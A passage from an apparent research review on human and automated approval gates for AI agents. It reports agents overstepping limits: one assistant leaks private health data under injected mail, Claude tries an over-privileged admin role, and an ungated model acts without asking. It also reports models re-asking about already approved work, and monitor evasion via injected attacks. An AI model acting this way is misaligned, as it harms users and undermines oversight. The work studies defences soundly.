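| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No tests on tasks already solved | 38.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| No tests chosen to make the lesson fail | 37.4% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| No tests of gain on new tasks | 36.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| A language model's judgement instead of verifiers | 36.7% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
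| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |

Without the tests chosen to make a lesson fail, the agent completed only 2.4 points fewer tasks, but the share of harmful lessons almost tripled. A team that watched only the completion rate could easily miss that increase. The result for the language-model judge fits what Asadolahi and colleagues found about judges that don't look up outside evidence.

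Passing 16 tests is limited evidence that a lesson is reliable, because a lesson that fails on one such task in ten would still pass all 16 about 19 per cent of the time. A tester needs 59 passes in a row to be 95 per cent sure that a lesson fails on fewer than 5 per cent of such tasks. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that accounts for chance, but the experiments used the simple averages. With eight tasks for measuring gain, the stricter formula at 95 per cent confidence subtracts more than 2 from a gain that can't exceed 1, so the stricter gate would never commit anything.

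### Two risky edits to a health assistant

In *Safe Personal RSI*, Pei, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on two changes they had deliberately made risky. They developed the gate for Kicker, a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, here meaning only edits to an assistant's prompt. An "autonomy" edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers for its owner and keep its reports short. A "stress" edit added pressure to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions.

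The 29 test cases used invented email, calendar, health and marketplace content. In 28 of them, outside content tried to make the assistant overstep. In the remaining case, the owner had authorised the request. In one case, the owner asked for routine inbox handling, and a message claimed that reimbursement required forwarding a medical visit summary to an outside company. With the stress edit, the model GPT-5.6 Luna drafted a reply containing private health information in two of three runs.

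The gate used 16 cases to search for failures and decide on each edit, leaving 13 for the final evaluation. When it confirmed a failure, it undid parts of the edit to find the cause and tried up to two repairs. An edit could pass only if its most frequent type of violation occurred in at most 10 per cent of runs, and no more often than the most frequent type under the current prompt. Its utility score also had to be at least as high as the current prompt's, unless the edit was clearly cheaper and almost as successful. The score rewards successful runs but deducts points for cost, delay and asking for confirmation, so it slightly favours an assistant that asks its owner less.

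Across GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-14B, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, twelve on risk and eight on utility. The attempts were repeated trials of the same two edits, so they amount to only six decisions, one for each model and edit. Seven of the eight utility rejections came from Sol, where the edits caused at most one violation in 140 attack runs. The gate eventually admitted an edit in each of four extra trials on Sol that used fixed rules as the only judge. Sol's utility rejections probably reflect tiny differences in score more than danger.

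The results for Qwen3-14B show the gate's value more clearly. The original prompt led to violations in 21 of 140 attack runs. Adopting the autonomy edit without the gate raised this to 39, and the stress edit raised it to 55. The gate rejected both edits every time, which avoided the increase. But rejecting an edit only preserves the current prompt, which already failed in 15 per cent of runs. Adding a handwritten rule about the owner's authority to the original prompt gave 17 violations, though the difference from 21 could be chance.

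None of the 20 repairs in this study, which added standard warnings to the edited prompt, passed its check. In Qwen's tests involving prices and job offers, violations rose from 30 per cent of runs under the original prompt to 82 per cent with the autonomy edit. Undoing the edit reduced them to 34 per cent, while adding one or two warnings left them at 77 per cent. The comparison is rough because the stages used different numbers and mixes of runs, but it suggests that removing a bad instruction works better than adding another to contradict it.

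In a later test, a language model rewrote the faulty instructions. On Luna, the rewritten stress edit passed the gate. It cut violations from 9 in 84 attack runs to none, and the assistant completed the owner's task safely in all 87 runs, up from 78. A broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority gave the same counts. The researchers had given the rewriting model general rules about authorisation, so the experiment doesn't show that the procedure can discover such rules. People who can state a boundary in advance may as well write it down and use the tests to check that it works.

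Pei and colleagues also developed a repair on an older Qwen model and transferred it to Qwen3-14B, where it cut violations under stronger attacks from 58 to 15 in 84 runs. In the same comparison, a handwritten rule that covered only passwords and verification codes left 56 violations. The repair had passed the gate on the older model, but in the final evaluation the repaired assistant failed the one request its owner had authorised. With only one authorised case among 29, the tests can hardly detect an assistant that has become too reluctant to help.

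### A deleted memory that came back

Pei and colleagues separately tested the assistant's stored memories, which the prompt gate doesn't control. They deleted an itinerary entry and confirmed it was gone from the database. After 11 minutes with no activity, an entry was back. The original content and the conversation history were still available, so a background process had probably extracted the fact again. An entry came back in all four configurations they tried, and in 10 of 12 runs in a later comparison of four models. They didn't test the software's more thorough way to forget, which clears summaries and cancels pending background work.

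A refused candidate could return in the same way. If the owner rejects the appointment rule but the old messages remain, a background process could store the same conclusion without going through the gate. The gate's log of refusals would prevent this only if the system checked new memories against it.

### Waiting for a second observation

A system can also hold back an inference until separate evidence supports it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work. Each belief takes the form "when condition C holds, action A produces result Y". The agent may use a belief for predictions and plans only after enough different episodes, objects and tests support it, with the required numbers fixed in advance. For instance, if one batch of a chemical breaks down at 90 °C, the agent must see the same result with another batch in a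 later episode. Counterexamples narrow a belief's scope or stop the agent from using it.

The event that prompted a belief can't validate it, and successes the agent achieved by using the belief don't count as new support. This would stop the appointment assistant from growing more confident each time an unasked move was followed by silence, because its own rule caused those moves.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time with EvoBelief and 42.5 per cent without learned rules. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1 and 44.8 per cent. These comparisons are between the whole system and no learned rules, so they don't show how much the waiting contributed.

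Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, compare two memory designs that differ mainly in how long they wait. Their agents trade in simulated markets and can update what they have stored after each of five learning episodes. At each stage, the researchers freeze a copy and test it on episodes the agent has never seen. One design adopts a rule after a single episode. The other keeps it pending until a second episode produces the same strategy under the same conditions. The scores below are relative to an agent that learns nothing:

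| Test | Rule after one episode | Rule after two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes in a similar setting | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| New episodes in an altered setting | −0.166 | +0.062 |
| Improvement after the market's pattern reverses, two updates later | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Waiting for a second episode to produce the same proposal removed most of the harm but brought almost no benefit. The agent that waited also seemed worse at replacing an outdated rule, although no method's improvement after a reversal was statistically significant. The second episode doesn't have to show that the proposal worked, so if a model misreads "either works" the same way every time, a second reading won't catch the mistake.

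*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns rules for what an agent should remember about people and labels each rule tentative, supported or established. If a supported personal rule appears for a large enough share of the users who have personal rules, the system applies it to everyone without human approval. To keep existing rules from biasing the evidence for them, the system chooses the examples it learns from by task results, not by how closely the agent followed the rules. On one in-domain test of personalised answers, the full system scored 73.5 per cent, against 64.5 per cent for the best alternative.

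This is a reasonable way to learn which details are generally worth keeping, but would be a poor way to grant permissions, because other owners can't agree on the next owner's behalf.

### When old tests protect outdated behaviour

Tests on old tasks can mislead when the old behaviour is no longer right. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulated markets, the pattern the agent had learned reversed. SkillBoost, a method that rejects an update if a quarter or more of its test cases get worse, then tested several rewritten sets of instructions. One gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on earlier ones. Another lost 8.9 points on the new task but gained 5.3 on earlier ones. SkillBoost rejected both. Without its rejection rule, it would have chosen the second, which had the better overall average despite doing worse on the new task.

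The appointment assistant would face the same problem if its owner changed jobs. Tests built from the old calendar would still reward moving meetings that the owner now wants left alone. Somebody has to decide which old cases still represent what the owner wants, because the test scores can't be used to identify them.

Lin and colleagues also compared accepting updates freely with accepting them only on evidence of improvement and limited losses. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but missed a better update in 16.5 per cent of cases, while free acceptance missed none. Under either policy, the selection tests agreed with performance on unseen tasks only about 56 per cent of the time, so the safeguards made the gate stricter without making it better at distinguishing good updates from bad ones.

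Strictness still helped. Under free acceptance, only 9.3 per cent of accepted updates improved performance on unseen tasks, so a gate could refuse most of them with little loss. The safeguards raised scores by 0.37 in similar settings and 1.42 in altered ones. Offering the gate four candidates instead of one raised scores by 0.19 in similar settings but lowered them by 1.46 in altered ones, which suggests that, with more candidates, the gate tended to select ones that happened to suit the tests.

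A single run of a test can mislead too. Lin and colleagues ran two tests of one fixed set of instructions 50 times each. An agent using the instructions did better than the agent that learned nothing in 43 of the 50 runs in a familiar setting, but worse in 48 of the 50 in an altered one. An approver who saw one result from the familiar setting would probably have approved the instructions.

### What the tests leave to the owner

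FGSE excludes any task whose result its verifier can't score reliably, which rules out much of what matters about preferences. For the appointment rule, a program could confirm that two meetings no longer overlap and that every guest has accepted the new time, but an assistant that moved the hospital appointment would still pass. To make it fail, somebody would have to write into the test that hospital appointments must stay where they are. The owner needs to make that decision first, and a test can then apply it to thousands of cases.

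Tests are also weak evidence about situations unlike the ones they contain. Tang and colleagues show that if up to 10 per cent of the probability in the test mix shifts to other cases in real use, a certified failure rate of 5 per cent could really be as high as 15 per cent. Promotion can cause such a shift. The old clashes date from when the assistant always asked first. Once colleagues notice that the owner's meetings move easily, they may start booking over them, and a replay of the old calendar would not include those bookings.

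The appointment figures give a rough idea of how much work remains for the approver. In FGSE's best configuration, 3.6 per cent of committed lessons did harm. If the same share of tested appointment rules were bad, promoting them all would lose the owner about 1.7 minutes per move compared with display-only. An approver who wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good rules would need to catch about 62 per cent of the bad ones to do better than display-only, down from 73 per cent when 5 per cent of rules were bad. However, the bad rules that reach the approver are those the tests missed, and a person may also find them harder to spot.

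## Experiments on how well people catch bad proposals

The approver of a gate on the appointment rule has to refuse roughly 62 to 73 per cent of bad candidates for the gate to beat display-only. The threshold depends on how many bad candidates the automatic tests have already removed. In experiments, people's catch rates range from about 14 per cent for dangerous commands to 82 per cent for mistyped numbers, so a gate's value depends heavily on what the approver checks and under what conditions.

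### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people approving an agent's actions. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, using a model that sorts commands into safe and risky.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran when a tester approved the command.

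Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. The other combinations follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
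| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that refused a command whenever either the classifier or a tester did would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they fit the worry that bad proposals that get past automatic checks are also harder for people to spot.

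Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could a difference between the groups: people who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

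The setting could have made the testers less likely than ordinary users to refuse the command. They were working on unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, so they had little idea which files mattered. They also had none of their own work at risk, and a developer would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete a week of their work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. Both facts should have made them more likely to refuse. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

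Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which is a serious gap because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The study covers only the approval of actions, not decisions about what the agent may do in future.

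### Errors that people see and errors that they miss

People do much better when someone asks them directly whether an answer is right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at LMU Munich and the University of Maryland, reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

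The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. Of the remaining seven, on which the researchers scored everyone, four were wrong. How often participants noticed depended on the type of error:

| What was wrong | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Digits mistyped or confused | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
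| A figure that broke the definitions given in the instructions | 31% |

Anyone who compared the suggestion with the table could see the first two errors. To catch the third, a participant had to understand the rules for what counted, which were summarised at the bottom of every screen. In another case, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

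The most likely flaw in the appointment rule is of the third kind. If the proposal cites fourteen messages, the owner can check that all fourteen exist and contain the quoted words, but still miss that every message concerned an internal meeting and that the rule would also cover the hospital. Listing sources in a proposal helps people find copying errors, but it doesn't show them which cases the evidence covers.

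The total time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for conditions and personal characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. These results give little support to the idea that a ten-minute review would catch 95 per cent of bad rules, but they don't rule it out, because participants spent about a minute on each table.

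Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures. Seeing three bad suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference, so an approver who has just seen the system fail may not examine the next proposals more closely.

### When people know that the proposal came from an AI

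Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals check a machine's judgement less carefully than a colleague's. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list beside the exercise labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Each teacher saw either four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the proposed mark too harsh, or only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the proposed mark too lenient. The researchers also randomly labelled the proposed mark as coming from a human colleague or an AI.

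The outcome was the gap between the teacher's own mark and the fair one. With a harsh mark, the gap averaged 1.38 points under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). With a lenient mark, the label made no significant difference.

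The error that remained under both labels is more worrying for a gate than the 22 per cent, which has attracted most of the attention. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points off. In the harsh case, the average teacher corrected only about half of that error, even though the checklist almost gave the answer. In the lenient case, the average teacher corrected less than half. Some teachers may have had their own views about partial credit, but the proposed mark seems to have pulled their judgement towards it under either label, so removing the AI label would have fixed only a small part of the problem.

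The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. They also found that teachers' views of the grader's ability accounted for much of the effect, but the researchers asked about those views after the marking, when teachers may have been justifying what they had just done.

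If the pattern holds outside grading, approvers will let strict proposals through a gate more easily than generous ones. An approver might question a rule that lets an assistant spend more money, but approve without question a rule that treats a customer as a fraud risk. Each teacher in the experiment did only one exercise, and no real pupil's mark was at stake, so this is only a hypothesis about gates.

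### Rare errors and reliable systems

Each tester in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts, whereas more than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions experiment were wrong. This difference matters because people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

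Rarity probably explains part of the gap between 14 and 82 per cent, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to work out how much. Good automatic tests remove most of the bad candidates, so the approver sees fewer of them and becomes more likely to miss the ones that remain. The owner needs a lower catch rate when there are fewer bad rules, but some of that benefit disappears if the owner also becomes less watchful.

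A more reliable system can have the same effect. Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration* the writer Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that agents that usually work correctly can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

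*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of everyday AI use with 12 participants, found that people could describe having paid less attention but often didn't recognise the lapse at the time. An approver's assurance that they read every proposal is therefore poor evidence that they did.

Older research on automation suggests that turning a model's inferences into system behaviour will make later errors harder to catch. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As machines took over more of the work, people performed better in routine conditions but coped worse when the automation failed. The losses were most marked when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

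Promotion crosses that same boundary. Once the assistant moves meetings by itself, the owner loses practice and stops following the details. A designer who accepts a weak gate because "the user will notice if it goes wrong" is relying on attention that automation tends to reduce.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list many ways to keep approvers alert. Approvers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer questions about their reasons, review related actions together, take breaks, or check work that contains planted errors. The researchers draw on earlier studies to argue for these measures but report no new experiment, and the evidence is stronger for some measures than for others.

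#### Changed instructions

The best evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) studied the proctors of the Duolingo English Test, an online exam. A model flags test takers whose typing rhythm suggests they are copying a text, and a proctor reviews the video and accepts or rejects the alert. The researchers attached fake alerts to 170 sessions in which neither the model nor a proctor had found cheating, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' real work.

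The researchers then changed the written guidelines and repeated the test with another 170 sessions. The old guidelines listed irregular typing as a sign of copying, which made the check partly circular because the model also looked for irregular typing. The new guidelines removed that sign, added the presence of an outside text, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video.

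| Alerts rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake alerts, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

The most encouraging result on human approvers came from a change of wording alone. If the rejected genuine alerts were all correct, the change raised the proctors' advantage over random refusal (the catch rate minus the false rejection rate) from 0.41 to 0.58. Both figures are well above the 0.26 that the appointment gate needs to have any chance of being the best option.

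The comparison between the two tests is not conclusive, because they took place about five months apart with different sessions, and something other than the guidelines may have changed. Some of the rejected genuine alerts were probably false alarms, which would mean the proctors did better than the results suggest. The groups by nationality were small, but the first set of results shows that an average catch rate of 50 per cent can include a group for whom the rate is 18 per cent.

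In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the study, Ortmann Lee (2026) added that the proctors regularly scored above 90 per cent on their usual accuracy measures. An approver can score that high by agreeing with a system that is usually right, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether they catch its mistakes.

For the appointment rule, an equivalent instruction would be to approve it only after finding support outside the messages the assistant cites. The owner could check last month's calendar for meetings the rule would have moved, since rereading the fourteen cited messages would mostly repeat the assistant's own reasoning.

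#### Judging first

If a suggested answer pulls people's judgement towards it, people should do better when they decide before seeing it. Neither the teacher experiment nor the emissions experiment can show how much better, because both gave every participant a suggestion.

Researching a question after seeing a model's answer doesn't seem to be a reliable way to catch its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers from a model that the participants knew was usually but not always right. *Confirmation bias* (2026), the version presented at a 2026 conference, reports that participants in the main experiment became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. Ortmann Lee describes a similar effect in an experiment from the Wharton business school, where people who consulted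 a faulty AI on reasoning questions followed its wrong answer about 80 per cent of the time.

The appointment gate could easily have the owner judge first. Before displaying its rule, the assistant would ask, "Which meetings, if any, may I move without asking you?" An answer such as "team meetings, but never on the same day" is an instruction, so the assistant has less need to infer anything. Any difference between that answer and the proposed rule would also expose exceptions the model missed. Judging first looks like the most promising remedy for preferences, where the approver knows things the system doesn't, but it still needs a direct test.

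#### Stated reasons

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking approvers "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Such questions might make people think, but a badly placed one could make the gate worse. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half did, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it.

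A gate's losses can grow while its accuracy stays the same, because approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one rarely do equal harm. If the catch rate and the false rejection rate at the appointment gate both fell by five percentage points, missed bad candidates would add 0.25 minutes of loss per candidate, while newly accepted good ones would recover only about 0.1 minutes. Requiring a written reason to refuse a rule but only one click to approve it encourages people to approve. Approving a rule should take at least as much work as refusing it.

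#### Incentives and training

Half of the participants in the emissions experiment could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no meaningful effect. It averaged about seven and a half pence per person, so the result is weak evidence about professionals whose jobs depend on careful review. However, more motivation would probably not have helped people catch the errors that required understanding the rules, and Beck and colleagues think most participants were already trying.

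These studies leave training largely untested. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the teacher experiment, argues that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers on that basis.

#### Fewer prompts

Anthropic's figures support asking approvers less often, but they also show that this achieves little alone. If the number of prompts caused the entire fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent, keeping every approver fresh would more than triple the rate, but approvers would still miss five dangerous commands in six. Cutting 200 proposals a week to ten is worthwhile mainly because it leaves time for a different kind of review, with counterexamples, an independent first answer and a search for outside evidence.

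### Classifiers for acts and people for authority

This evidence gives companies good reason to let classifiers take over much of the routine approval of single acts. A classifier doesn't tire and takes almost none of the user's time. If it caught 89 per cent of bad appointment rules, it would beat display-only even if it refused up to 71 per cent of the good ones, because the gate would no longer need anyone's attention. But Anthropic measured the 89 per cent on dangerous commands, and nobody knows how such a classifier would do on inferred preferences.

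Engineers can also repair a classifier in a way they can't repair an inattentive person. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find out what Anthropic's classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

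Some evidence suggests that people can make good machine output worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Expert graders scored the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with a model averaged 4.34. The strongest models scored above 6 on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who used weak ones.

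Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the best models' work to their own level. That may be right, but the participants talked to a chatbot and handed in whatever they chose, rather than deciding whether to approve a finished answer. Some may therefore have asked poor questions or used the chatbot for only part of the task. The trial is evidence against assuming that a person always improves a model's work, but it doesn't measure how often approvers refuse good proposals.

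In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment that gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than they would have by simply following it. People can therefore trust a system too little as well as too much, and either mistake makes an approval gate less useful.

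The argument for keeping a person is that a classifier needs a limit, already set by a person, to compare an action with. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. With the appointment rule, the owner never asked for meetings to be moved automatically, so a person still has to decide whether they should be.

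Ortmann Lee separates the two decisions with an example from exam proctoring. A model flags headphones, but the proctor sees that the object is a hearing aid. If the only options are "flag" and "don't flag", the proctor chooses "don't flag", and the system may wrongly record the alert as a detection error, although the object did look like headphones. She solves this by asking separately whether the detection is correct and whether it warrants a violation. A promotion gate could likewise use separate questions, first on whether the owner really was relaxed about those fourteen meetings, then on whether the assistant may move others without asking. Classifiers may become better than people at checking the first. The second is about granting authority, which an owner can reasonably refuse while fully agreeing with the inference.

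*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, argues that people can serve many different roles in automated systems, and that a regulator has to know which role it wants before it can design for success in that role. Anthropic's result is a strong reason to replace approvers whose role is to spot dangerous commands. But if their role is to decide what a system may do on their behalf, a classifier with a better catch rate can only advise them, not replace them.

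An owner who clicks "yes" without understanding the rule has only formally approved it. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what a system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Without those conditions, the main effect of approval is that somebody can be blamed if something goes wrong.

A classifier should have the power to refuse or delay a candidate, but not to promote one that needs new authority. Existing practice already tends this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits and planned with their agents before the work began, as well as checking it afterwards. Anthropic lets users write rules that the classifier must never override, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production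 systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also accepts that people can't approve every action by an agent. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk and reversibility, with approval requirements that can relax as an agent proves reliable. Choosing decision points this way fits the evidence well, but relaxing the requirements needs a limit. An assistant that has chosen meeting times well for a year has shown that it is competent, but its owner may still want to make the decision. Relaxing a requirement also turns an inference into system behaviour, so it should itself need human approval.

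### No direct measurement of promotion gates

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people refuse bad candidates at a promotion gate. The studies here concern individual commands, emissions figures, marks and cheating alerts. In studies of inferred preferences, people have judged whether statements about themselves were true, but not whether a system should be allowed to act on them.

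People might catch more bad proposals when reviewing rules than when reviewing commands, because a proposed rule arrives less often and looks more like a decision. In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. The 39 per cent isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of those plans deserved rejection. People might instead catch fewer bad rules, because they have to imagine the future cases in which a rule would do harm, and the emissions experiment suggests that they are poor at spotting errors that aren't visible in what they are shown.

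The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask owners to write down what their assistant must never do without permission, wait a few weeks, and then have the assistant propose rules, some of which would break those limits in cases the proposal doesn't mention. The owners' earlier answers would show which rules they should refuse, whereas studies of preferences normally have no correct answers to check against. Researchers could randomly assign owners to see counterexamples, to state a view first, or to see only "95 per cent confident". They could then count how often owners refuse good and bad rules and use those rates in the gate formula. Designers now have to borrow these values from data on people approving shell commands.

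## Tests of whether a system obeys the approver's decision

An approval gate works only if the system stops after a refusal and acts after an approval. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both behaviours in language models, agent frameworks, and automated workflows published online. They found a few workflows that carried out refused work, and many runs in which approved work never happened.

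Both faults make a gate less useful. At the appointment gate, an approver who catches 80 per cent of bad candidates gains 0.34 minutes per candidate over display-only. If the system carries out one refused candidate in 15, the gain falls to 0.08 minutes. If the system instead loses half of the approved candidates, good and bad alike, the gate does slightly worse than display-only, because the owner still spends half a minute on each review.

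A lost approval can also be dangerous. If the owner approves the rule "never move medical appointments" and the system drops it, the owner relies on a protection that doesn't exist.

### Stopping refused work and finishing approved work

Deng and colleagues define two obligations. Refusal safety means that nothing a person has refused happens after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. Bounded authorisation completeness means that the system finishes approved work within a set number of steps, provided that the approval still stands, its conditions hold and the work is possible. Only the latest decision counts, so the outstanding work is

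P = A_latest ∖ done,

where A_latest is the set of actions that the latest decision approves, and done is the set that the records show as complete. An owner who approves one move and refuses another in the same reply creates an obligation of each kind.

Measuring only whether a system completes approved work, or only whether it holds back refused work, shows little about whether it obeys the approver. On 100 test cases, a dummy system that did nothing never carried out refused work, but it also completed no approved work. Another dummy system that did everything completed all the approved work and all the refused work.

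Deng and colleagues ran each case twice from the same starting state and with the same proposed operation, which they approved in one run and refused in the other. They read the effects from the system's own records instead of relying on the model's account or asking another model to judge. If approved work was missing, they carried it out on a separate copy of the data to confirm that it had been possible.

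### Models that ask again

The model tests used a simulated online shop, where an agent changes orders and addresses for customers. Nothing outside the model blocked actions that the approver had refused, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour.

| Model | Approved work completed | Refused work carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
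| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In total, the models carried out 293 of the 300 approved operations and none of the 300 refused ones. In five of the seven failures, the model asked the customer again about something the customer had already approved. One of those questions was arguably justified, because the model had found a price difference. In one of the other two failures, the model confused two addresses, and in the other, the model lost track of an approved exchange during a longer conversation.

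The models also did nothing the customer had refused in 72 further refusals where the conversation included an urgent delivery, an older and broader consent, or some other reason to go ahead. But no failures in 100 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent for each model. Deng and colleagues also chose the cases for their risk, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

The models completed 97.9 per cent of a further 3,300 approvals. When the approval restated the exact action, GPT-6.1-Sol's completions rose from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed two tasks in all five runs only with the restatement, and three only without it. None of these differences was statistically significant when counted by task. An approver loses little by writing "yes, add the rule for internal meetings" instead of "yes", but this doesn't reliably make the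 model complete the action.

A model that obeys refusals may still act before anyone can refuse. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for electricity grid operators whose approval gate is ordinary code outside the model. Each approval uses up a single-use token tied to that operator, session, tool and exact set of arguments. Across 1,416 runs with four models, no action that needed approval ran without it. When they removed the whole control layer from one of the models, it carried out all 45 requests for such actions without asking.

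This is good evidence for enforcing approval outside the model, though the test script approved the proposals and never refused one. The gate also can't detect whether a proposal matches the request. In three runs, the model proposed an action on one power line when the operator had asked for two, and the gate held the faulty proposal for approval like any other, so only the approver could have noticed the missing line.

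### Frameworks that lose approvals

An agent framework is the software that schedules an agent's steps, pauses for a person's answer and then resumes. Deng and colleagues gave several frameworks fixed proposals and decisions, so that the framework had to be the cause of any missing work.

After a pause, CrewAI 1.15.37 failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved effects, but it obeyed all 672 refusals. The framework had saved both the decision and the business data, but when it resumed a workflow with parallel or branching steps, it no longer counted the approved step as pending. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, it carried out all 672 approved effects. The runs repeat 42 proposals in different arrangements, so they show one reproducible fault but don't measure how often CrewAI loses approvals in normal use.

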